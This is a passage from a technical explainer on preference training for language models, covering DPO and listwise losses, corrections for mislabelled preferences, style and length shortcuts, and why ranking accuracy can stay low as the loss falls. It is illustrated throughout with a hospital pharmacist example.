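If the pharmacist swaps B and C by mistake, one of the six pairs is wrong, and (A, D) is unaffected. If they put D first instead, three pairs are wrong and C is last. Developers who keep only the best and worst answers would then train on (D, C), which rewards the dangerous answer and penalises the cautious one. With the Plackett–Luce loss, the first training step raises D with a weight of 0.75 and lowers C with a weight of 1.08, the largest weight of the four.

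*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* measured the effect of both kinds of error on rankings of four UltraFeedback answers, using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The ranking with B and C swapped scores 0.67, and the one with D first scores 0. With the Plackett–Luce loss and clean training data, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.36 on new prompts. Swapping the two closest answers in every training ranking lowered this to 0.32, while moving a lower-ranked answer to the top of every ranking lowered it to 0.10. A hospital with little time for checking should therefore check the top of each ranking first.

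### Why wrong labels carry so much weight

DPO's gradient weight, $\sigma(-m)$, is largest for pairs whose implicit rewards contradict the label. Once the model has begun to learn the correct preferences, these include mislabelled pairs.

Suppose the model has learned from many prompts to prefer correct doses to wrong ones, with a typical margin of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.12, and a reversed pair has a weight of 0.88. If 10% of the labels are reversed, they contribute 45% of the total weight. At a margin of 2.2, the effects of the correct and reversed labels cancel out, and the margin stops growing. Random errors like these limit the margin but leave the order correct.

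That balance depends on the model not distinguishing the mislabelled pairs from the others. A large model trained for several passes on a few thousand pairs can memorise individual answers, including the one with the wrong dose that the pharmacist ranked first by mistake. Errors can also follow a pattern. If tired readers regularly miss wrong doses in fluent answers, the model will learn to write fluent answers with wrong doses, and no method that assumes random errors will prevent this.

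### Corrections that assume a flip rate

The simplest correction is *label smoothing*, also called conservative DPO. Developers choose a flip rate $\varepsilon$ and count every label as right with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

For a single label, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but the smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.2 for a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. Beyond that point the gradient pushes the margin back down, which limits the damage a single mistaken label can do.

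Smoothing does not remove the errors that are already in the data, however. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that it gives a biased estimate of the loss on clean labels. They propose a different combination of the same two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The second term now has the opposite sign, so it subtracts the expected contribution of the reversed labels. For example, if a pair's true label gives a margin of 1, the ordinary loss for that label is 0.313. With a flip rate of 0.1, the corrected loss is 0.188 if the label is right and 1.438 if it is reversed. The average over nine correct labels and one reversed label is 0.313, the same as the loss on clean data.

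The corrected loss adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the gradient weight of every pair, or 0.125 in this example. Training therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction on reversed pairs, and it needs more data for the more numerous correct pairs to outweigh them. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the method needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO would with clean labels. This factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 6.3 at 30%. At 50% the labels contain no information and the factor is undefined.

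Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on the film review task with 40% of the labels reversed. The average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the corrected loss. Ordinary DPO also averaged 0.99 with clean labels.

Both losses require a flip rate, which developers rarely know, and a wrong guess changes the target margin. Suppose that 90% of pharmacists, judging carefully, prefer A to D, and that slips reverse 10% of the recorded verdicts at random. A is then preferred in 82% of the records. The ideal margin on clean verdicts would be 2.2, but ordinary DPO, which assumes no flips, has a target margin of 1.5 on these records.

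| Assumed flip rate | Ideal margin with label smoothing | Ideal margin with the corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (too low) | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10% (true rate) | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 20% (too high) | 0.8 | No limit |

Smoothing moves the target further from 2.2 at every setting, because it further weakens a signal already weakened by the slips. The corrected loss recovers the right margin if the assumed rate is right, and part of the difference if it is too low. If the assumed rate reaches 18%, the share of records against A, the correction attributes all of those records to slips and the margin grows without limit, so it is safer to assume too low a rate than too high a one. Even with the right rate, the corrected loss on a single memorised pair has no lower bound, so developers still have to stop training early.

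Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by testing several values on held-out data. On Anthropic's conversations, where nobody knows the true rate, 0.1 worked best of the four values they tried. A hospital could also measure its own rate by showing pharmacists some of the same pairs again a month later. This would reveal slips and near-ties, and most of the remaining disagreements between pharmacists would be real.

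### Protecting a whole ranking

The losses above correct one pair at a time. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* applies a similar idea to a complete ranking:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}$ is the Plackett–Luce loss, and $\rho$ sets how much the developers distrust the rankings. The second term uses the ranking with the highest loss under the current model. This ranking always lists the answers from the lowest implicit reward to the highest, so there is no need to check all 24 possible rankings.

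In the earlier example with implicit rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the recorded order has a loss of 1.94. The worst order, D, C, B, A, has a loss of 4.94. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the combined loss is 2.09. Spreading the rewards further apart lowers the loss for the recorded order but raises it for the worst order, which keeps the model from becoming too confident.

With two answers, this method is the same as label smoothing when the implicit rewards agree with the label. When they disagree, the recorded order is the worst case, so the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. The method therefore limits confidence but does not discount labels that the implicit rewards contradict. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model, again measured in Kendall's tau, are consistent with this.

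| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest two swapped in all rankings | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Lower answer moved to top in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Lower answer moved to top in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Compared with the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss, the smaller setting of $\rho$ did slightly worse on clean rankings and slightly better on corrupted ones, with a clear gain only when every ranking had the wrong winner. The larger setting did worse in all four rows. Developers have to tune $\rho$ on rankings they trust rather than set it to the share of rankings they believe to be wrong.

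### Looking for the individual mistakes

A single flip rate implies that errors are as likely on obvious verdicts as on difficult ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip vary from pair to pair, which is more realistic for a hospital, where pharmacists presumably make more mistakes on rare drugs and long answers.

Two methods from 2026 use the margins to estimate whether each label is correct. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares a pair's margin with the recent average and computes three weights, for the label being right, the label being reversed and the answers being tied. These weights are applied to the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the two answers swapped and a term that pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with ordinary DPO because the margins carry no information at first.

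Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded order, the method replaces it with

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

At $w=1$ the model trains on the pair as usual, at 0.5 the pair has no effect, and at 0 the model trains on the reversed preference. A penalty for lowering $w$ keeps it at exactly 1 for every label that matches the model's ranking or only mildly contradicts it.

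Luo and colleagues compared the methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, reversing some of the labels at random. The figures are percentage win rates against DPO trained on the original labels. Smoothing and the corrected loss had an advantage because they used the true flip rate.

| Method | No flips added | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
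| Label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Noise-corrected loss | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability weights | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Smoothing did worse than no correction, as expected from the example with A and D. The two methods that assess each label held steady with up to 30% of labels reversed, but it is doubtful that this was because they found the mistakes. Both also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed. With 20% of labels reversed, 20% of PLC-DPO's correction fell on the reversed pairs, the same share as if it had been applied at random. The reliability weights put 43% of their correction on the reversed pairs, but at least half of the labels they flagged were correct.

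Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own experiments. With 20% of labels reversed, their method rated a reversed pair as more suspect than an unreversed one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

No method can always tell from one verdict whether a label is sound or reversed. Luo and colleagues prove that if the two are equally likely and the true margin $m$ is known exactly, the best possible test still misjudges the label with probability $1/(1+e^{|m|})$, which is 5% at a margin of 3 and 27% at a margin of 1. These errors remain because a surprising verdict may come from an expert who honestly prefers the other answer. On close calls, getting a second pharmacist's opinion therefore helps more than improving the algorithm.

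These methods also depend on most of the other labels being right. If one pharmacist notices a rare drug interaction that colleagues regularly overlook, the model learns the colleagues' view first. The pharmacist's correct label then has a strongly negative margin, and the method may discount or reverse it. Losses that assume a flip rate cannot single out that label in this way.

### Whether to drop close pairs

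When two answers are nearly tied, neither order is really wrong, and it is common practice to drop such pairs. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found some support for this. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and the set with the largest rating gaps gave the best model while the set with the smallest gaps gave the worst. Training on close pairs can also lower the probability the model gives to both answers.

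Pang and colleagues nevertheless argue for keeping difficult pairs. Their method, MixDPO, sorts pairs by the gap between the two answers' scores, from largest to smallest. It uses DPO for most pairs, but when the gap is below 0.5 points, it switches to SFT on the chosen answer and ignores the rejected one. MixDPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO and 8.9% for SelectiveDPO, which filters out difficult pairs. On Arena-Hard, though, the MixDPO model scored four to five points below the DPO model.

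SelectiveDPO measures difficulty differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping pairs rather than keeping them. In a more direct test, Pang and colleagues ran the same DPO stage on the sorted pairs, then either stopped or continued with SFT on the close ones. Continuing raised the length-corrected win rate while lowering the uncorrected one only slightly. But the result depended heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-corrected win rate to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the rate to 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training.

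A hospital can safely keep close pairs for SFT only if a pharmacist has marked the chosen answer as acceptable. If B and C are both acceptable, imitating either does no harm. If two answers both recommend a wrong dose and differ only in tone, SFT on the better one would still teach the model to recommend a wrong dose.

Two answers can also be close in wording and far apart in quality. When a pharmacist corrects only the dose in an answer, the original and corrected versions form one of the clearest comparisons the pharmacist can provide, but a filter based on text similarity would remove the pair. Developers should filter on the expert's rating of the difference in quality, or let the expert declare a tie and use one of the losses that allow ties.

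### What a majority vote does to a minority view

The usual remedy for disagreement is to ask several experts and take the majority view, which works well against careless mistakes. If each pharmacist is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement between experts that is poorly described as independent mistakes. Three psychiatrists scored 360 model answers to people describing mental health problems, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight criteria. Disagreement was greatest on answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and smallest on answers about ADHD.

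Part of the disagreement is a difference in overall strictness, which doesn't affect a ranking. One psychiatrist's scores averaged 4.19 out of 5 and another's 3.64. But when scoring whether answers respected the limits of an AI's role, the stricter psychiatrist gave 92% of them a 2, while the more lenient one gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. The lenient psychiatrist would therefore have ranked answers that the stricter one considered equally inadequate.

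Interviews showed that both psychiatrists had reasons for their scores. The strict one gave high marks only when the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. When the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one nearly always gave a 2, and the average of 3 matches neither one's standard. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such averages may not reflect any real clinical approach.

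A majority vote has a similar effect on rankings. Suppose two general pharmacists prefer B, which gives only a dose, to C, and a kidney specialist prefers C because the patient's kidney function is still changing and any fixed dose may soon be wrong. The vote produces the pair (B, C) and discards the specialist's objection. DPO then treats the preference as certain and can widen the margin without limit. If the developers keep all three verdicts, the ideal margin is only 0.7, because it depends on the share of experts on each side. The model still favours B, but much less strongly.

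Deciding each pair by majority vote can also produce a cycle. If three pharmacists rank the answers A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No single ranking fits all three results, even though each pharmacist's own ranking is consistent.

Experts' stated criteria do not always help a model imitate their judgments. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model to imitate each of nine specialists who had scored business proposals. Adding a specialist's written criteria to the background information lowered the model's accuracy for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that some of the judgment was tacit. They also note that the specialists described their criteria after scoring and may have been rationalising.

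Reasons for a single verdict are more concrete. The hospital could have three pharmacists rank the answers to a tenth of its prompts, then review the ones they disagree on without seeing each other's rankings. This would remove most slips, and the pharmacists could mark near-ties as ties. A senior pharmacist could then read the reasons behind the remaining disagreements. If the kidney specialist noticed a fact that the others missed, the specialist's verdict is right and should replace theirs. If they disagree about how much caution doctors want from an assistant, the hospital has to set a policy or keep the disagreement in the data.

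## Learning the style of preferred answers instead of their substance

Even if the experts rank every pair correctly, a model can learn the style of the preferred answers instead of their substance. A preference pair records which answer won but not why, so the model can lower its loss by learning any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers. If the chosen answers tend to be longer or more formal, making long or formal text more probable will widen the margin between chosen and rejected answers. This is called *shortcut learning*, and researchers call such features *spurious*.

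Suppose the hospital has 100 pairs like (A, D). The pharmacists look only at the dose and always choose the answer that has it right, which is the longer answer in 80 of the pairs. A model could learn to favour the longer answer without learning anything about doses. If it favoured the longer answer by a margin of 1.4 in every pair, it would rank 80% of the pairs correctly, and its average loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.500.

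Learning to prefer correct doses doesn't remove the incentive to favour longer answers. If the correct dose adds 2 to the margin of every pair, the average loss is 0.127. Adding a further 0.8 for the longer answer lowers the average to 0.100, because the decrease across the 80 pairs where the preferred answer is longer outweighs the increase across the other 20. Although no pharmacist chose an answer for its length, the model's implicit rewards now give the longer of two equally correct answers a 69% chance of being preferred.

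Style also affects more tokens than substance does. The dose in a medical answer may take up one or two tokens, while tone and layout affect most of the answer, and the margin sums the changes in log-probability over all its tokens.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, show that when a simplified policy scores answers by a weighted sum of features, the first training step changes each feature's weight in proportion to its average difference between chosen and rejected answers. In the example, that difference is 1 for the correct dose and 0.6 for length. A spurious feature can also gain weight by occurring together with a real mark of quality. Adding more pairs of the same kind does not generally fix this. Length would end up with no weight if the experts' choices followed the Bradley–Terry model on substance alone and the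 trained model could measure substance perfectly, but real models recognise a long answer much more easily than a correct dose.

They also trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated with quality in the training data. After DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the details no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. Testing only on data like the training set would have missed the problem.

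Their remedy, *tie training*, adds pairs of answers that are nearly equal in quality but very different in irrelevant details, and picks the winner of each pair at random. The random labels pull the margins on these pairs towards zero, so the DPO loss doesn't need to be changed. With tie training, accuracy was 92%, 83% and 87%. The researchers knew which details were irrelevant because they had built the task, but a hospital would have to identify those details first.

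### Pairing an expert's text with a model's

Many specialist projects already have documents written by experts. Using these as the chosen answers and the model's own output as the rejected ones means nobody has to rank anything, but the answers in every pair then differ in their author's style as well as their substance.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how much a feature reveals in such data. If a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and a share $p_r$ of rejected answers have the feature, guessing the winner from that feature alone succeeds with probability

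$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 10% of pharmacists' texts and 80% of the model's texts contain bold headings, guessing from the headings alone which text in a pair is the pharmacist's is right 85% of the time. This figure assumes that the pharmacists and the model write independently, and collecting more pairs from them doesn't change it.

Curci and colleagues studied answer pairs in which one AI model wrote every chosen answer and a smaller one wrote every rejected answer. Geng and colleagues had good results with this kind of data. On school mathematics problems, a classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, could tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones. It scored a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

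They then trained a small OLMo 2 model on each kind of data. The original data, in which an AI judge ranked answers from many models, raised its average over four tests by 4.8 points, while data from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.1. Style may not explain the whole difference, because only the original data used a judge. In a separate experiment without a judge, drawing answers from nine models gave better averages than fixed pairs for three of the four models trained, but still fell well short of the judged data.

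In *LDP*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used colonoscopy reports by expert endoscopists at two hospitals as the chosen answers and reports from the base model as the rejected ones. They wanted the model to learn the experts' style and conciseness as well as their diagnostic focus. But when the expert's report is both shorter and more accurate, the pair doesn't show which difference matters more.

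After DPO, the physicians' average score rose from 6.7 to 7.2 out of 10, while two measures of textual overlap with the reference reports, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, fell slightly. The physicians' score is weighted 40% for clinical accuracy, 30% for completeness, 20% for terminology and 10% for usability. Only the total was published, so better terminology could account for some or all of the gain. The score of 7.2 is also an average over only four selected cases.

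Expert-against-model pairs can do more harm when the model can already answer many of the questions correctly. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, first trained models on new facts, then applied DPO with reference answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. In one dataset, 67% of the rejected answers were factually correct, as were 85% in the other. DPO therefore mostly lowered the probability of correct answers because of their phrasing. On questions about facts that change over time, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 73.8%. On questions about long stories, it fell from 56.2% to 52.8% with the settings of the original DPO paper.

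Removing the pairs with a correct rejected answer only restored accuracy on the story questions to 56.5%, about where it started. The remaining pairs still differed in style. Yamamoto and Kawahara instead reversed the preference in the style-only pairs and weighted them to cancel the style signal in the others. If 40 pairs out of 100 contain a factual error, each of the 60 reversed pairs gets a weight of two thirds, so the effects of style are equal and opposite at the start of training. Accuracy rose to 98.2% on the changing facts and 59.2% on the stories. An AI judge decided which rejected answers were correct, but a hospital could give this task to its pharmacists.

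### What DPO rewarded in medical image models

In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (June 2026), Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues looked for both problems in models that answer questions about medical images and write X-ray reports. In such text, a single word like "left" or "right" can decide whether the answer is correct. The researchers first checked which words had become more probable during training.

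The researchers compared DPO with MMedPO and their own method, FIRE-MPO. MMedPO gives clinically important pairs more weight, but like DPO it assigns one margin to a whole answer. FIRE-MPO rewards only the words that differ between the two answers. Models trained with each method scored the same chest X-ray reports and medically incorrect versions of them. A program tagged findings, body parts and measurements as medical words.

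The table gives the percentage of reports on which each method came first. A method comes first on a correct report if it raises the log-probability of the words most, relative to the shared reference model, and on an incorrect report if it lowers it most. Three equally good methods would each come first 33% of the time.

| Words scored | DPO | MMedPO | FIRE-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical words, correct reports | 14.0 | 27.0 | 59.0 |
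| Medical words, incorrect reports | 16.5 | 25.1 | 58.4 |
| Other words, correct reports | 36.2 | 33.4 | 30.4 |
| Other words, incorrect reports | 34.8 | 33.6 | 31.6 |

Of the methods compared, DPO came first least often on medical words and most often on other words. The test only compares methods, so it doesn't measure what share of DPO's reward went to medical words. FIRE-MPO had an advantage because its loss directly targets the clinically decisive words. MMedPO didn't have that advantage, but it still came first on the medical words of correct reports about twice as often as DPO.

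The researchers then tested reference answers as the chosen ones. The references were usually short and structured, while the models wrote longer explanations. After DPO on these pairs, the model matched the references' length but did not become more medically accurate. Its *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs with a positive margin, still rose, so a developer watching that figure would have thought training was going well.

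Their remedy begins with the model's own answer. If it contains a clinical error, a language model, acting as editor, corrects only the wrong words. The edited version becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. If the answer is already right, the editor inserts a plausible error, and the original becomes the chosen answer. For reports, the instructions allow changes to at most two or three words per sentence. Both answers therefore have nearly the same length, layout and phrasing. The edited version is chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, so traces of editing are a less reliable clue to which answer is preferred.

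To test the pairs separately from the new loss, the researchers used the same loss to train HuatuoGPT-Vision, a 7-billion-parameter medical model, on each of three kinds of pairs. The figures are percentage accuracy on SLAKE and VQA-RAD, two sets of questions about medical images.

| Pairs | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Reference chosen, model's answer rejected | 56.6 | 57.4 |
| Both answers in the reference's style | 62.1 | 61.2 |
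| Both answers in the model's style, minimally edited | 63.6 | 58.1 |

Matching the style of the preferred and rejected answers improved scores on both tests, by as much as seven points on SLAKE. The model's style worked better on SLAKE, while the reference style worked better on VQA-RAD, where the answers are short.

The full method also limits the reward to the edited words and adds a KL penalty for each token. Another term reverses the preference when noise covers the relevant lesion in a copy of the image, to discourage the model from giving the right answer without the visual evidence. The next table shows the average score over the two question sets and a set of chest X-ray reports.

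| Training | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| DPO | 64.5 | 62.7 |
| FIRE-MPO | 69.7 | 67.4 |

FIRE-MPO beat DPO by 5.3 and 4.7 points. For HuatuoGPT-Vision, the DPO model's scores on the two question sets match those in the last row of the previous table, so it seems to have trained on minimally edited pairs already. If so, the 5.3 points measure the gain from adding the new loss to those pairs, and the benefit of removing the style gap is additional.

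Most of the gain came from the text side, since the average was still 69.3 without the noisy images. Without any KL penalty, the score for X-ray reports fell from 80.7 to 58.4, because the reward covered only a few words and nothing prevented the rest of the text from getting worse. The edits came from language models rather than doctors, and all the tests were in radiology.

If a hospital's pharmacists make pairs for ordinary DPO by correcting doses in the model's answers, they should also make some pairs by putting a wrong dose into a correct answer. Otherwise, their way of writing a dose would appear only in the preferred answers, and the model could learn to favour that style instead of the correct dose.

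### Length

Length is the best-documented shortcut, partly because it is easy to measure. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that when chosen answers are systematically longer, the gradient favours longer text. In the data that Curci and colleagues generated with fixed pairs of Qwen and Gemma models, the chosen answer was longer in 81% to 87% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original data from many models. But length is not the only shortcut. In their OLMo 2 pairs, the chosen answer was longer less than half the time, and training on those pairs still gave poor results.

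On-policy candidates reduce differences in style, but they don't remove differences in length. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model write four reports for each chest X-ray and used an automatic score, GREEN, to pick the best and worst. The chosen reports were on average only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones. Across most of the training methods they tested, including DPO, models with higher GREEN scores also tended to write longer reports. The researchers therefore devised a version of GREEN that penalises reports longer than the radiologist's. They also cite earlier work in which DPO amplified a slight bias towards long answers in the preference data.

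One type of correction adds a length term to the margin inside the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

Here $|y_c|$ and $|y_r|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 and a chosen answer 60 tokens longer than the rejected one, the loss attributes 0.6 of the margin to length. At the start of training, this lowers the pair's gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.35. If the chosen answer is 60 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.65.

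Such corrections can go too far or fail. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested several on MultiPref, a human-annotated dataset. R-DPO, which penalises length, removed 77% to 89% of the increase in length that DPO caused, but the model then preferred the shorter answer. SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers, produced even longer answers than DPO. On Yamamoto and Kawahara's story questions, however, SamPO cut the answers down to only the chosen option. A length correction therefore has to be tested on the data in question.

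The right length is also hard to define. A pharmacist may prefer A to B because A has an extra sentence about the blood test, and penalising length would discourage that sentence along with any padding. Using an AI judge may not solve the problem either. For the larger model in the *BA-DPO* experiments, the judge ranked the training methods in order of answer length.

### Do clinicians choose on style?

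Clinicians' preferences may depend less on style than these results suggest. On MedArena, a website for comparing AI models, clinicians enter their own medical questions and choose between answers from two randomly selected models. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026, *MedArena*) had collected 1,571 preferences covering 12 models by November 2025. They calculated Bradley–Terry ratings for the models, then recalculated them with terms for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.96.

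The order at the top changed somewhat, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking dropped from first place to third. Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804, but length had no significant effect after accounting for the other features and the models' overall ratings. Bold text made an answer more likely to win, and lists made it less likely.

Clinicians gave a reason for about a tenth of their choices. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may prefer answers that are wrong but persuasive.

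These results are good evidence that style did not decide which models clinicians liked best, but weaker evidence that DPO on the same choices would be safe. A model's rating averages over many questions, and its advantage in substance can outweigh the effect of formatting. DPO trains on individual pairs and has no separate term to account for the effect of bold text. The model can also learn from differences between answers that the experts ignored. In the example with 100 pairs, the pharmacists ignored length completely, but length still predicted 80% of their choices.

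### Checks for shortcuts

Developers can look for shortcuts before training by fitting a simple classifier to features such as length, bold text and lists. If the classifier predicts the experts' choices on unseen prompts much better than chance, the model could learn to rely on these features instead of substance. This does not prove that it will, since longer answers may also contain more useful detail.

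After training, they should report reward accuracy separately for test pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, shorter or about the same length. On pairs like those in the example, a model that only favours length would score 80% overall, but 100% where the chosen answer is longer and 0% where it is shorter. Pairs matched for length and formatting give a fairer test of substance, though the model can still favour answers for their tone or vocabulary.

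*Counterfactual edits* are more precise because they change one thing at a time. Developers can take a pharmacist-approved answer and change only the dose, making it wrong. The approved version should have a clearly higher implicit reward. Developers can also rewrite the approved answer in another style without changing its content, and the difference in implicit reward, or margin, should then be close to zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) measure reliance on style by averaging the squared margin over pairs that differ only in style, so that preferences in opposite directions do not cancel.

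*One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a similar test to reward models, using verbose rewrites of correct solutions to mathematics problems. One 8-billion-parameter model preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 56% when it was verbose. DeBERTa, an older model, had the opposite bias, preferring the correct solution 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was verbose. Developers should therefore test for a bias in either direction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) extends the tests to structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery, and finds that training on counterfactual examples reduces the biases.

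If the margins on style-only pairs are large, developers can add similar pairs to the training data as ties. Moya, Matlia and colleagues found that using the ties with the largest margins reduced reliance on style as much as using randomly selected ties, and required fewer of them. The hospital should keep some pairs out of training for the final test, and have a pharmacist confirm that each rewrite left the advice unchanged. It should also check the answers the trained model writes, because a model can pass every test on fixed pairs and still produce longer answers with the same wrong doses.

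## Why the loss can fall while good answers become less likely

Even with correct rankings and matched styles, training may not make the good answers more likely. The DPO loss depends only on the margin, and different changes in probability can produce the same margin. In the earlier example with beta at 0.1, A became more likely, D became less likely and the loss fell to 0.313. Two worse outcomes give the same loss.

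| Outcome | A (chosen) | D (rejected) | Margin | Loss | Likelier answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rises, D falls | −40 → −38 | −35 → −43 | 1.0 | 0.313 | A |
| Both fall | −40 → −42 | −35 → −47 | 1.0 | 0.313 | A |
| D stays ahead | −40 → −38 | −25 → −33 | 1.0 | 0.313 | D |

When both the preferred answer, A, and the rejected answer, D, become less likely, A ends up about 150 times as likely as D, but only a seventh as likely as it was before training. When D stays ahead, training has shifted the model towards A, but the model would still write D about 150 times as often. A developer who watches only the loss cannot tell these outcomes apart.

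### Wrong orders that training rarely corrects

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Reward accuracy only requires a positive margin, so the pair in which D stays ahead counts as correct under reward accuracy but wrong under ranking accuracy.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy in well-known open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets, where guessing between two answers gives 50%. On one dataset, four models scored between 40% and 42%. Chosen answers are often longer, which lowers their probability, but dividing by length raised those scores only to 53% or 54%. Perfect training would have given well over 90% at typical values of beta.

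The reference models started with many pairs in the wrong order, and DPO corrected few of them. Chen and colleagues trained three models on Anthropic's conversations and followed individual pairs. In the run they describe in most detail, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss fell steadily, but when the loss on unseen pairs was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order. Most of the progress came from widening the margins on pairs that were already in the right order.

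They also derive how low the loss must go to correct a pair. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability higher than the chosen answer's by $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

When D starts at −35 and A at −40, $c$ is 5 and the loss has to fall to 0.474. When D starts at −25, $c$ is 15 and the loss has to fall to 0.201, so a loss of 0.313 is not enough. If $c$ is 50, which is quite possible for two long answers, the loss has to fall below 0.007.

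Later work supports the finding. In their 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues state when the ideal policy favours the chosen answer and estimate how often it does not. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model, their estimate was 45.5% of one set of UltraFeedback pairs. It is based on an average reward gap of only 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry means that the chosen answer wins 50.5% of the time. With gaps that small, the estimate is practically the share of pairs that the reference model ranked in the wrong order before training. That share is high for a model that had already been through preference training.

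They then deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data. DPO on the remaining pairs gave length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 15% to 17%. Their own loss, CPO, which subtracts an offset from the margin so that training keeps widening the margin for longer, gave 24% to 28%. With an ordinary reference model, CPO's lead was much smaller (26.6% against 25.1%). *FocalPO* (2025) takes the opposite approach and concentrates training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

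Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ranking accuracy is a poor target in itself. Early in training, it rose with the win rate of the answers the model wrote. Once the parameters had moved far from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. A hospital could therefore use ranking accuracy to find pairs that training has failed to correct, but should judge the model by the answers it writes.

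### Where the lost probability goes

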